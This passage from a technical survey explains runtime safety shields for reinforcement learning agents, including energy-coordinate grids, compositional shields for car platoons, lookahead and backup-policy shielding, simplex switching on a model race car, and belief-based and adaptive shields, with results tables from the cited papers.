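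Merging makes the table smaller but doesn't save any computation, because the program has to fill in all the cells first.

### Coordinates that follow the motion

A grid of height and velocity works poorly for a falling ball. Both values change as the ball falls, so it moves diagonally across the grid. The states in one cell end up spread over several others, and the shield rules out an action if even one of those cells is dangerous.

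Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, use the ball's energy instead of its height. For a ball of mass 1, the energy is

E = 9.81 × height + ½ × velocity².

The ball's energy E stays constant in free flight. A ball at rest at a height of 5 metres has an energy of 49.05. A tenth of a second later, it is at 4.95 metres and falling at 0.98 metres per second, and its energy is still 49.05. On a grid of energy and velocity, the ball therefore stays in the same row until it bounces or the player hits it, and large cells are enough.

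The program finds the cells reachable from a given cell by converting that cell's points back to height and velocity, running the simulation as before, and converting the results to energy and velocity. If the list of reachable cells is complete, the shield is as safe as one computed on the ordinary grid.

The second coordinate also matters. With energy and height, every cell came out unsafe, because a rising ball and a falling ball at the same height and speed have the same energy and so share a cell.

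The same paper considers a satellite that must avoid round obstacles as it circles a central point, and a pole balanced on a moving cart. The satellite's natural coordinates are its angle and distance from the centre.

| System | Cells before | Cells after | Tree nodes before | Tree nodes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 176,400 | 27,300 | 4,913 | 544 |
| Bouncing ball | 520,000 | 650 | 940 | 49 |
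| Pole on a cart | 900 | 400 | 99 | 32 |

The satellite's shield took 10 seconds to compute instead of 2 minutes and 41 seconds. For the ball, the paper reports 1.3 seconds instead of 19 minutes, but this comparison is doubtful because the 19 minutes come from the 2023 experiments, where the grid had 3.6 million cells, not 520,000. The 2023 grid with 900,000 cells took little more than two minutes, so the real gain is probably closer to a hundredfold than a thousandfold. *Uppaal Coshy* gives a cleaner comparison because the same tool computed both versions. There the new coordinates reduced the grid from 1,430,000 cells to 1,300 and made the computation 44 times faster, cutting it from 218 seconds to 5.

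Someone has to find the right coordinates, though, and choosing energy or polar coordinates depends on knowing the physics. Brorholt and colleagues knew of no quantity that stays constant for the pole, so they ran the safety calculation for only three steps on a coarse grid, fitted a curve to the middle of the region that still looked safe, and measured the pole's rotation speed relative to that curve. This cut the number of cells by just over half.

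### One shield for each car

Better coordinates don't help much when there are too many variables. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, consider a line of cars in which each has to stay between 0 and 200 metres behind the next. Once a second, every car except the front one chooses to brake, keep its speed or accelerate. Ten cars have ten speeds and nine gaps between them, or 19 variables. If a speed can take 16 values and a gap 200, that makes about 6 × 10³² states. A single driver looks at only three variables, the car's own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them, which have 51,200 combinations.

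Computing a separate shield for each car from those three variables doesn't work. A car in the middle can't stop the car behind from running into it. In the model, such a collision leaves both cars unable to move, so the middle car can't keep its distance from the one in front. Because no action by the middle car can prevent this, the calculation finds no safe shield.

The solution is to let each car's shield rely on the cars behind it. The rear car has no car behind it, so its shield guarantees without any assumptions that it won't hit the second car. The second car's shield can then assume this and guarantee that the second car won't hit the third, and so on up the line. Brorholt and colleagues proved that the shields together keep the whole line safe. The proof depends on this order because if two cars' guarantees each held only as long as the other did, both could fail at once without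 either failing first.

In this method, each shield relies only on assumptions that other shields guarantee. The Pac-Man shield also divided a large problem into small ones, but it combined the separate results with a formula that could underestimate the danger.

For three cars, Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a joint shield after 12 hours, with less than 3% of the work done. At that rate it would have taken more than two weeks. With the maximum gap lowered to 50 metres, the joint shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate shields took 3 seconds. With the full 200 metres, a single car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and they copied it to all nine controlled cars in a line of ten. The method also worked for a chemical plant with ten storage tanks that feed one another, where the shields took less than a second.

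Separate shields can be stricter than a joint one because each car has to be ready for anything the car in front might do. Two cars under a joint shield could brake or accelerate together and so drive closer to each other, but separate shields don't require the cars to communicate while driving.

The designer also has to write the individual guarantees by hand, which Brorholt and colleagues call "an art". For the tanks, the original requirement was that none may overflow and that the last two must not run empty. But one of these two can't meet its demand unless the tanks that supply it also have something left, so the designers required that none of the ten run empty. The guarantees also have to form a chain without loops, which suits a line of cars better than a crossroads where every car has to watch all the others. As an alternative to the fixed order, *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding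 for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) searches for sets of individual obligations that together imply the overall requirement, and the agents then learn which set gives them the highest reward.

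## Looking ahead with a simulator or a backup policy

A shield can check a proposed action by simulating some number of steps ahead from the agent's current state, and block the action if it leads to something unsafe. This requires no grid of cells or table of risks, but it is hard to know how many steps are enough.

### Searching five steps ahead in Atari games

*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) presents a shield of this kind for games from the Atari 2600 console. The state of such a game fits into 128 bytes of memory and a few registers and timers, but its rules are hard to extract from the code, so there is no convenient model to analyse. The shield only needs an emulator, a program that imitates the console, to play the game forward and then go back to an earlier point.

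Before each move, the shield looks for a path of H steps that contains no unsafe state. It first tries the moves the agent would make without the shield. If these are safe, the shield allows the agent's action. Otherwise it backtracks and explores other paths, then plays the action the agent ranks highest among those that begin a safe path. If there is no safe path, the shield allows the agent's original action.

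One safe path is enough because the games are deterministic: the same actions from the same state always have the same result, so the risk of each action is either 0 or 1. In a game with random events, the shield would have to consider every outcome of each action, as the Snake shield does.

The console has 18 possible actions, so there are up to 18^H paths of H steps. That is 5,832 paths for three steps, 1.9 million for five and 3.6 trillion for ten. The shield rarely has to explore them all, since it quickly finds a safe path from most states and stores unsafe paths from one move to the next. Giacobbe and colleagues report that the extra computation is minimal while the agent's own choices are safe, but grows exponentially with H. The emulator waits while the shield searches, so the search had no deadline in their experiments.

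### What the search could fix

To test the shield, Giacobbe and colleagues wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games. Some properties depend on the score or the number of lives left, and a program checks others using the colours of pixels on the screen. In *Assault*, for example, the player must not overheat the gun by firing too often. In *Bowling*, one property forbids missing all the pins and another forbids any throw that isn't a strike.

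They first ran seven trained agents without a shield, starting each game from 30 slightly different states. Of the 301 combinations of agent and property, only 72 were safe in all 30 runs. There were 24 properties that every agent violated, including the one about overheating, even though an agent can satisfy that one by briefly not firing.

Giacobbe and colleagues then added a five-step shield to two of the agents. With the shield, both agents satisfied all the properties that the researchers call shallow, meaning that a safe way out still exists at most ten frames before any violation. Overheating is one of these. But one agent violated 26 of the 43 properties in every run, with or without the shield, and the other violated 21.

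Some of these properties are very demanding, such as the one that requires a strike on every throw. Others depend on looking further ahead than the search can. For example, a bowling ball that misses all the pins was thrown hundreds of frames earlier, and searching even 100 steps ahead would involve about 10¹²⁵ paths.

### A car that can no longer stop

A search that is too short can overlook a distant danger and approve every step into a state where that danger can no longer be avoided.

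Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 10 metres per step. In each step it can hold its speed or brake, and braking lowers its speed by 1 metre per step before it moves. If it starts braking now, it will travel 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45 metres before it stops. The shield looks three steps ahead. If the car holds its speed once and then brakes twice, it travels 10 + 9 + 8 = 27 metres, so the shield lets it hold its speed whenever the wall is more than 27 metres away.

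| Distance to wall | Three-step shield | Distance left after holding speed | Can the car still stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | allows holding | 50 m | yes |
| 50 m | allows holding | 40 m | no |
| 40 m | allows holding | 30 m | no |
| 30 m | allows holding | 20 m | no |
| 20 m | finds no safe path | – | no |

The shield lets the car hold its speed at 50 metres, which makes a crash unavoidable by the time the car reaches 40 metres. It doesn't detect the problem until two steps later, at 20 metres. When ghosts surround Pac-Man, the shield may have failed in the same way.

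At this speed, a ten-step search would be long enough. At 20 metres per step, the shield would need to search twenty steps ahead, which would mean about a million paths even with only two choices per step. The designer also has to know in advance how long the search must be, which is harder for a walking robot than for a car.

*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) presents a shield that simulates a limited number of steps in a learned model of the game. Additional neural networks, called safety critics, estimate the danger after the last simulated step. This lets the shield account for later dangers without a longer simulation, but the estimates can be wrong.

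### Checking that there is a way out

The shield doesn't need to predict the distant future if every simulated path must end in a state known to be safe forever. For the car, that could be standing still in front of the wall. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) combines this requirement with a backup policy, a simple controller that tries to bring the system into such a state. For the car, the backup policy is to brake.

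The check takes three steps.

1. Simulate the agent's proposed action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, simulate the backup policy for up to N steps.
3. If the simulation reaches the final set without passing through an unsafe state, carry out the proposed action. Otherwise, carry out the backup policy's action.

When the car is 60 metres from the wall, holding its speed for one step leaves it 50 metres away, which is enough room to brake, so the shield allows the action. At 50 metres, holding the speed would leave only 40 metres, which is too little, so the shield brakes. If the agent proposes nothing safe after that, the car stops 5 metres from the wall. But the shield checks the agent's proposal again at every step and returns control as soon as the agent proposes something safe, such as steering away.

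Induction shows that this works without a time limit. A state is recoverable if the backup policy can safely reach the final set from it within N steps. The system starts in a recoverable state. From any recoverable state, the shield carries out the agent's action only after checking that the next state is recoverable. Otherwise it carries out the backup action, which moves the system one step along a safe path to the final set, so the next state is recoverable too. If the system is already in the final set, the backup policy keeps it safe. Every state the system visits is therefore recoverable, and all recoverable states are safe.

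The proof assumes that the car starts in a state from which it can still stop in time. If it starts 40 metres from the wall at full speed, it will crash whatever the shield does. The proof also assumes that the model is right. If the road is icy and braking reduces the car's speed by only half a metre per step, the car needs 95 metres to stop instead of 45. Finally, the car must be safe forever once it reaches the final set. A parking spot on a railway crossing doesn't meet this condition, because a train could hit the parked car.

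The shield also has to respond in time. Bastani points out that a check that runs out of time can count as a failure, in which case the shield uses the backup policy, whose next action is already known to be safe. A slow computer therefore makes the car drive more cautiously without making it less safe, provided the backup policy itself can always respond. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that, in a similar design, the guarantee holds only if the backup controller and the check both run in every control cycle, so the system is unprotected if the program that contains them crashes.

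### The part computed in advance

For a car on level ground, the final set is easy to describe. Bastani's experiment used a harder system, a cart that must balance an upright pole. The pole can stand still, but the slightest disturbance will make it fall, so "upright and motionless" doesn't work as a final set. The system needs a controller that keeps correcting the pole and a region of states in which this controller is certain to succeed.

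To find the region, Bastani uses a function V that is small when the pole is nearly upright and the cart nearly still, and larger the further the system is from that condition. If V never increases from one step to the next under the controller while it is at most some number ε, then a system that starts with V at or below ε stays there. If all the states where V is at most ε are also safe, they can serve as the final set.

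Proving that V never increases means proving that a certain polynomial is never negative. This is intractable in general, so the program tries to write the polynomial as a sum of squares, which standard software can do efficiently. For example, x² − 2x + 2 is never negative because it equals (x − 1)² + 1. Some non-negative polynomials can't be written this way, so the method may find a smaller region than necessary. The equations of the cart and pole aren't polynomials, so Bastani replaced them with close polynomial approximations, and the proof covers only those approximations.

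All this, as well as training the backup policy, can happen before the agent runs. The pole behaves the same way wherever the cart is, so the program can compute the region once and shift it to the cart's current position. At run time, the shield only has to simulate one path and test whether it enters the region. The design is therefore partly offline, although the offline part is far smaller than a table.

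A full table would have to record whether each state is recoverable. With 100 intervals for each of the four variables, the table for the cart and pole would need 100 million cells. For a robot among obstacles, each obstacle whose position can vary would add two variables and multiply the number of cells by 10,000. Model predictive shielding tests only whether one particular state is recoverable, given where the obstacles are now, so it never computes the whole set of recoverable states.

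The backup policy can be a neural network that nobody has verified outside the final set. If the policy fails from some state, the simulation shows the failure and the shield doesn't count that state as recoverable. A poor backup policy therefore restricts the agent without endangering it. In an experiment without a policy for returning to the final set, the shield kept the cart inside that set, where it could hardly move.

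Bastani trained an agent to drive the cart to the right in runs of 200 steps. The pole had to stay within 0.15 radians, or about 9 degrees, of vertical. The shield simulated the backup policy for up to 100 steps. In 200-step runs, the agent was safe even without the shield, so the shield only slowed it down. In 1,000-step runs, the agent without the shield spent almost all its time in unsafe states, while the shielded agent was always safe. The agent had learned to move fast for 200 steps, and its training had not penalised anything that happened afterwards.

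### One path instead of all of them

Each check follows a single path, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of steps. With 18 actions available at each step, a complete five-step search has about 1.9 million paths, and simulating 20 of them takes about as many steps as one 100-step check. A check can therefore look much further ahead than a complete search.

The shield is stricter as a result. It blocks an action whenever its one backup policy fails afterwards, even if some other response would have been safe. For example, if an action would leave a car too close to an obstacle to stop but with room to swerve, a shield whose backup policy only brakes would block it. The shield also replaces the agent's action with one of its own, whereas Könighofer and colleagues point out that their shield lets the agent choose any action that is safe enough. A designer could come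 closer to offering that choice by running the backup check on each available action. With 18 actions, that would take 18 simulations, and the result would still depend on one backup policy.

This strictness can stop an agent from getting anything done. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) tested agents that had to reach a goal surrounded by two rotating walls, each with a small gap. In one version with thick walls, the basic shield kept pushing the agent back out of the first gap, and in most runs the agent never got through. In many cases the shield intervened more often as training went on, because the agent learned to head straight for the goal.

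Their solution adds a planner, which runs when the agent's action fails the check. The planner searches several steps ahead for actions that bring the agent closer to its goal, using only states from which the backup policy could still bring it to safety. If the planner finds nothing, the shield uses the backup policy as before. The safety proof still holds because the agent never leaves the recoverable states.

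Across the eight tests with moving obstacles or walls, the new shield intervened 76% less often, averaging 21 interventions per episode instead of 90. These averages are based on the results for the individual tests. The paper's text gives 24.7 and 124.1, which don't match its table. The agents also earned at least as much reward in every test.

Unlike model predictive shielding, the planner searches ahead, but only when the agent's action fails the check. Each five-step search took an average of 0.4 seconds in unoptimised Python on a single processor core. The planner examined about 1,000 states, while a complete search with ten actions per step would have 100,000 paths. Looking further ahead sped up learning in one test, but agents with five-step and nine-step planners eventually performed equally well.

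### When the simulation is uncertain

The basic check assumes that the system does exactly what the simulation predicts. If the wind can push a robot sideways, one simulated path shows only one of many possible outcomes. Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, simulate the backup policy many times with random disturbances. They fit a box around the simulated states at each time step. The boxes form a tube, and the check succeeds if the whole tube is safe and ends inside the final set.

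The number of simulations depends on how much certainty the designer wants. Suppose a system has four variables, and the designer wants to be 99% confident that each box contains at least 99% of the possible outcomes. Li and Bastani's formula then requires about 600,000 simulations for one check, which would take about a minute even if each simulation took only a tenth of a millisecond.

So they also computed the tube offline, using 1,500 simulations from a single starting state, and reused it everywhere else. This is reasonable if disturbances have similar effects in different places, but it gives up the formal guarantee. In tests with a cart and pole and with two kinds of moving particle, the shielded systems were safe in all 150 runs of each test, which is enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 2%. But Li and Bastani called their method "still too slow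 for production systems".

Random disturbances also weaken the induction. If every step carries a small chance of a gust that no backup policy could handle, the risk of failure grows with the number of steps. With an independent risk of 1 in 10,000 per step, a robot that takes 20 steps a second has a 63% chance of at least one failure in just over eight minutes. Li and Bastani therefore guarantee only that the next state is very likely to be recoverable, and they explain that their assumptions allow no guarantee over unlimited time.

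Researchers are still developing shields of this kind for systems without an exact model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses Gaussian processes, statistical models that estimate their own uncertainty from data.

### Switching controllers in milliseconds

Control engineers used a similar design, the simplex architecture, long before model predictive shielding. It combines an advanced controller that performs well but is too complex to verify, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a switch that selects between them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps military aircraft from hitting the ground. Its simple controller carries out a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and then pulls it up.

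The switch can rely on a set of recoverable states computed in advance. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the common rule of shrinking this set by the furthest the system could move before the next check, and switching as soon as the system leaves the smaller set. A model car that drives at up to 1.5 metres per second and checks its position every 50 milliseconds would need a margin of 7.5 centimetres. Alternatively, the switch can compute at run time what the system could do next. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), designers must still choose between the online method, which takes computing time, and fixed sets, which restrict the system more than necessary.

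Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, tried the online method on a one-tenth-scale self-driving racing car. Every 50 milliseconds, their program calculates all the places the car could reach in the next second if it kept its current steering and throttle. It covers these places with rectangles, and does the same for the other cars, assuming they keep their speed and direction. If the car's rectangles overlap an obstacle, a wall or another car's rectangles, a cautious controller takes over.

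The program first divides the second into ten time steps. Before each new round, it estimates whether there is enough time left. If there is, it halves the length of the steps and starts again, which makes the rectangles fit more tightly. Even the first round's rectangles cover everywhere the car could go under the model, so stopping early can cause a false alarm but can't hide a collision that the model predicts.

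| Computer | Time allowed | Average time | Checks that took too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, simulated car | 10 ms | 7 ms | 0.1–0.3% |
| Laptop, simulated car | 25 ms | 15 ms | 2.6–2.8% |
| Computer on the real car | 10 ms | 5–6 ms | 0.6–1.6% |
| Computer on the real car | 25 ms | 9–10 ms | 0–0.03% |

The car's small computer seems faster than the laptop because it had less to compute. The real track was so narrow that the program often found an overlap early in a round and could stop there. Most of the late checks were probably harmless, since the 25-millisecond limit was half of the control period. In the slowest of the four settings with this limit, the longest check in each one-minute run averaged 32 milliseconds.

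These times are far shorter than the Snake shield's second or so, largely because the program considers only one command and a single prediction for each opponent. The Snake shield compares every corridor and follows every choice that either snake could make.

Once the cautious controller has taken over, the switch also needs a rule for handing back control. Bastani's shield hands it back as soon as the agent's action passes the check. Musau and colleagues wait until the advanced controller has proposed safe commands for 30 control periods in a row, or 1.5 seconds. Such a delay is useful because, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains, frequent switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each is stable by itself.

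Musau and colleagues tested the switch in simulated races with three advanced controllers. One followed a fixed path, one was a neural network that steered from camera images, and one steered towards the widest gap. Each controller drove 60 one-minute races without the switch and 60 with it. The totals below combine results for different speeds, obstacles and numbers of opponents.

| Advanced controller | Races with a collision, no switch | Races with a collision, with switch |
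|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 34 | 0 |
| Neural network | 41 | 12 |
| Gap follower | 6 | 10 |

The switch prevented most of the collisions, but the gap follower had more collisions with it than without it. All ten of its collisions with the switch happened at the lowest speed with the smaller number of opponents, a setting in which it had none without the switch. Musau and colleagues don't explain this. The cautious controller drives at no more than 0.3 metres per second and stops when an obstacle is within half a metre. The opponents drive at 0.5 metres per second, so one of them may have run into the slower car.

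This system doesn't meet the premises of the induction, so the remaining collisions don't contradict it. Musau and colleagues chose not to verify the cautious controller because they were mainly interested in the switch. Their check also looks only one second ahead and doesn't test whether the cautious controller could bring the car into a final set. Such a set would be hard to find on a racetrack, since a stationary car is safe only if the other cars avoid it. Musau and colleagues eliminated all collisions in later experiments by looking much further ahead, but the cautious controller then drove the car much more of the time.

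## Shields when the state or the model is uncertain

Most of the shields described so far assume that the agent knows its exact state and that the model's probabilities are correct. But a robot with a camera has to estimate its state from images, and its designers may not know how often its wheels slip. When the state is uncertain, the shield needs a safety result for each set of states the agent might be in. Uncertainty about the model means that every new measurement can make the stored results out of date.

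### An answer for every set of states

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) considers an aircraft that has to follow the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network estimates from each camera image which of five ranges the aircraft's distance from the line falls in, and which of three ranges its heading falls in. That makes 15 states, and in each the aircraft can go straight, left or right.

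If the network mistakes one state for another, a shield that relies on it will look up the wrong row of its table. Scarbro and colleagues therefore use conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces the single estimate with a set of states. In the simplest version, the designer takes images whose true states are known, records the score the network gave each true state, and picks a cut-off that 95% of these scores reach. For a new image, the set contains every state whose score reaches the cut-off, so it should include the true state 95% of the time.

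The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. Here is an invented example.

| Predicted states | Allowed actions |
|---|---|
| Slightly left | straight, right |
| Far left | right |
| Slightly right | straight, left |
| Slightly left or far left | right |
| Slightly left or slightly right | straight |
| Far left or slightly right | none |

In the last row the aircraft is stuck, because no action is safe in both states.

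With n states there are 2ⁿ possible sets, since each state is either in the set or not. That is 32,768 sets for 15 states and over a trillion for 40. Scarbro and colleagues point out that building the shield online can be particularly effective here, because safety results are needed only for the sets the network produces during the run.

This isn't a strong argument against computing in advance, though, because the slow part is finding the safe actions for each single state, and there are only 15 states. A shield can store these 15 rows and compare the relevant ones at run time, much as Corsi and colleagues combine their tables for single obstacles. The taxiing task also has fewer than 32,768 sets, because the network predicts distance and heading separately. Five ranges give 31 non-empty sets and three give 7, which makes 217 combinations.

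The 95% probability applies to a single image. If the errors are independent, the chance that all the sets in a 20-step run include the true state is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The method also assumes that new images resemble the ones used to set the cut-off, and the shield can break this assumption by changing where the aircraft goes. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new images with the shield switched on and repeating the procedure, but they leave open whether this would give the safety guarantee they want.

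Raising the confidence level makes the sets larger, so the aircraft gets stuck more often. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) measured this in simulated 20-step runs. At 95% confidence, the aircraft never got stuck but strayed too far from the line or turned too far in 75% of runs. At 99.5%, it did so in 12.5% of runs but got stuck in 85.5%, so it completed 2%.

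### Tracking probabilities

A set gives a state with a probability of 49% the same weight as one with a probability of 0.01%. The conformal shield also ignores all earlier images. An alternative is to track a belief, which is a probability for each state, and update it by Bayes' rule after every action and observation. A model in which the agent has to work with beliefs is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

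There are infinitely many beliefs, so no table can list them all. Scarbro and Mangal therefore compute the safe actions for each state before the run, as if the agent could see the state. During the run, their shield updates the belief and adds up the probabilities of the states in which a proposed action is safe. It allows the action if the total reaches a threshold β.

Updating the belief requires the network's error rates, which must be estimated from a limited number of labelled images. If the network never made a particular mistake in 100 images, the true rate of that mistake could still be as high as 3.6%, by the usual 95% interval. Scarbro and Mangal use such intervals in place of single error rates. The same history then gives a range of beliefs, and an action must reach the threshold for all of them.

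In their worked example there are two states, and the probability of state 1 is between 40% and 60%. An observation arrives that has a probability of 70% to 90% in state 1 and 20% to 40% in state 2. The lowest possible new probability of state 1 is

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 54%,

and the highest, calculated from the opposite ends of the ranges, is 87%. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield allows it at a threshold of 50% and blocks it at 60%.

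With more states, the exact range of beliefs has a complicated shape that gains corners at every step. Envelope, the strictest of the new shields, replaces it with a simpler shape that is sure to contain it, defined by a lower and an upper bound on each state's probability. Each bound is found by solving a linear optimisation problem, so a 16-state model requires solving at least 32 such problems after every observation.

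Scarbro and Mangal compared five shields, including the one by Carr and colleagues, which computes its results in advance for sets of possible states. The times are averages for one decision on the taxiing task (TaxiNet in their paper), which has the 15 states described above plus one for failure.

| Shield | What it tracks | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | only the latest observation | microseconds |
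| Carr and colleagues | the set of states still possible | microseconds |
| Single-Belief | one belief, ignoring uncertainty about error rates | 9.4 microseconds |
| Forward-Sampling | up to 500 sampled beliefs | 21.2 ms |
| Envelope | bounds that contain every possible belief | 83.1 ms |

Envelope took 83 milliseconds per decision, almost 9,000 times as long as Single-Belief. It could still make about 12 decisions a second, which is fast enough for many robots.

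### What the slower methods gained

The next table gives results for TaxiNet and for Obstacle, a grid task in which 50 states produce only three different observations. Each figure comes from 200 runs. For each shield with a threshold, the table shows the setting with the fewest failures.

| Shield | TaxiNet: failed | TaxiNet: stuck | Obstacle: failed | Obstacle: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1% | 99% |
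| Carr and colleagues | 9% | 91% | 1% | 99% |
| Single-Belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52.5% |
| Forward-Sampling | 26.5% | 26.5% | 8.5% | 86% |
| Envelope | 25.5% | 21.5% | 5.5% | 80.5% |

The first two shields have few failures because they stop nearly every run. Among the other three, the slower methods failed less often. On TaxiNet, Envelope's failure rate was ten percentage points lower than Single-Belief's, but part of this gap may be due to chance. Envelope's figure is for a threshold of 90%, and Single-Belief's is for 95%. At 95%, Envelope failed in 34% of runs, although a stricter threshold would normally mean fewer failures. Envelope's advantage was clearer when Scarbro and Mangal chose the network's error rates to cause as many failures as possible. At a threshold of 95%, Envelope then failed in 27% of runs and Single-Belief in 37.5%.

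On Obstacle, Envelope cut the failures from 16% to 5.5%, but it got stuck far more often and completed 14% of its runs, compared with 31.5% for Single-Belief. When the thresholds were chosen to maximise completed runs, Single-Belief completed 63% on TaxiNet and 42% on Obstacle, compared with 53% and 31% for Envelope.

In the Refuel task, which has 344 states, the robot cannot observe whether it still has fuel. Envelope was infeasible because its run-time calculation was too large. The shield of Carr and colleagues was also infeasible, because its offline calculation had to explore too many sets of possible states. Forward-Sampling took 384 milliseconds per decision, and at its setting with the fewest failures it got stuck in every run. The simple Observation shield, at a low threshold, completed 97% of its runs and failed in the other 3%.

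Shields also don't need to track beliefs when each observation nearly identifies the state. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, every shield that could run completed at least 97% of its runs.

The formal guarantee weakens quickly over time. For these tasks, a threshold of β guarantees a probability of at least β^H of staying safe for H steps, provided the intervals contain the true error rates. With β = 95% and 20 steps, the guaranteed probability is only 36%. A 90% guarantee over 20 steps would require a threshold of about 99.5%, stricter than any that Scarbro and Mangal tested.

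### Learning the model while acting

If the probabilities in the model are unknown, one option is to gather data first and then build a single cautious shield. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses sampled transitions to compute a set of possible values that contains the true probabilities with high confidence. The shield limits the total risk for every model with probabilities in this set and, under mild assumptions, provably allows every policy that is safe for all of these models. More data makes the shield less strict, but the data has to come from a simulator or from earlier runs, which the shield doesn't protect.

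Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect the data in a loop while the agent is learning. They assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are.

1. Compute a first shield without any data.
2. Let the agent train for 1,000 episodes and count how often each action leads to each next state.
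3. Use the counts to estimate a range for every probability.
4. Recompute the whole shield from these ranges with the model checker PRISM, and return to step 2.

Between updates, this is an ordinary offline shield. Over 10,000 episodes, the program computes ten such shields.

The shield can use the worst or the best values in the ranges. If an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a shield based on the worst case blocks it and one based on the best case allows it. Brorholt and colleagues mostly use the worst case.

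This caution prevents the agent from collecting data about actions that the shield blocks. The shield can't distinguish actions known to be dangerous from those nobody has tried. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent choose a random action without the shield 5% of the time, an average of five times in a 100-step episode. When they restricted these random choices to actions the shield allowed, the agent missed better routes in two of the five test tasks.

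In the gravity task, the agent has to visit checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in. An agent trained without a shield learned a policy that was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes. With the adaptive shield, the figure was 3.9%, about the same as the 4.5% for a shield computed from the true probabilities. But the agent earned a reward of only 8.3 with the adaptive shield, compared with 19.9 with the other shield, so not knowing the true probabilities mainly reduced the agent's reward.

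### How often to update, and how far to look ahead

Updating the shield more often had mixed results, even though each shield then rested on more recent data. The table gives the share of episodes in which the final policy was unsafe, averaged over 100 training runs. In "aircraft" the agent has to avoid another plane, and in "antlion" an ant has to get past a predator.

| Episodes between updates | Aircraft: unsafe | Antlion: unsafe | Antlion: reward | Gravity: unsafe | Gravity: reward |
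|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12.9% | 9.7% | −10.7 | 0% | −2.3 |
| 500 | 10.5% | 11.0% | −10.5 | 1.9% | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 5.3 | 3.9% | 8.3 |
| 2,000 | 7.0% | 4.0% | 6.1 | 8.2% | 12.9 |

In two of these tasks, updating every 250 episodes gave a less safe policy than updating every 2,000. In the gravity task, the shorter interval gave a safer policy, but the agent achieved almost nothing. Brorholt and colleagues conclude that no single interval is best for every task.

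The paper's observation about the aircraft task suggests why early updates can do harm. The agent first finds an imperfect route and collects most of its data there. The ranges for that route become narrow, so its worst case looks better than that of an unexplored route, even if the unexplored one is safer. The shield then keeps the agent on the first route. With an update after only 250 episodes, this could happen before the agent has seen much else. This effect also explains why using the worst case did not give the safest policies in this task.

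Updates can disrupt learning too. In three of the tasks, the agent's reward fell after the first update because the agent had learned to act under different restrictions. The reward recovered as training continued.

The number of steps the shield looked ahead had a larger effect in some tasks. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long.

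| Steps ahead | Crossroads: unsafe | Crossroads: reward | Gravity: unsafe | Gravity: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.6 | 47.1% | 24.6 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 9.6 | 21.5% | 22.2 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.6 | 6.9% | 13.6 |
| 100 | 0% | 5.1 | 4.0% | 8.3 |
| 200 | 0% | 5.1 | 1.5% | 1.2 |

With a horizon of 75 steps and a risk limit of 5%, the shield still let the agent take the dangerous road, presumably because most of the danger comes near its end. By the time the shield can detect the danger, the agent can no longer switch roads. The three-step shield let the car drive too close to the wall for the same reason.

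Unlike the online Snake shield, this one can use a long horizon, because the models have at most 2,000 states and a single computation covers all of them.

The loop is designed for a model that is unknown but fixed. If the probabilities change partway through, the old counts remain in the estimate, so the shield adapts slowly. Könighofer and colleagues' online shield would use a changed map in its next computation, but somebody must still supply the correct probabilities.

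### A proof with parameters to fill in

In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use a formula with parameters as the shield. They prove in advance that the formula is safe for every model that fits the parameters. The agent fills in the parameter values as it learns, so it doesn't have to recompute the shield.

One example is a train that has to stop before a certain point on the track. A train moving at speed v that brakes at a rate b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. The shield lets the train accelerate for another control period only if it could still stop in time afterwards. This is the same idea as the backup policy in the previous section, but with a formula instead of a simulation.

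The train's actual acceleration differs from the commanded one. If the controller commands u, the train accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The shield therefore uses the braking rate it can count on, which is

lowest possible θ × full braking command − highest possible φ.

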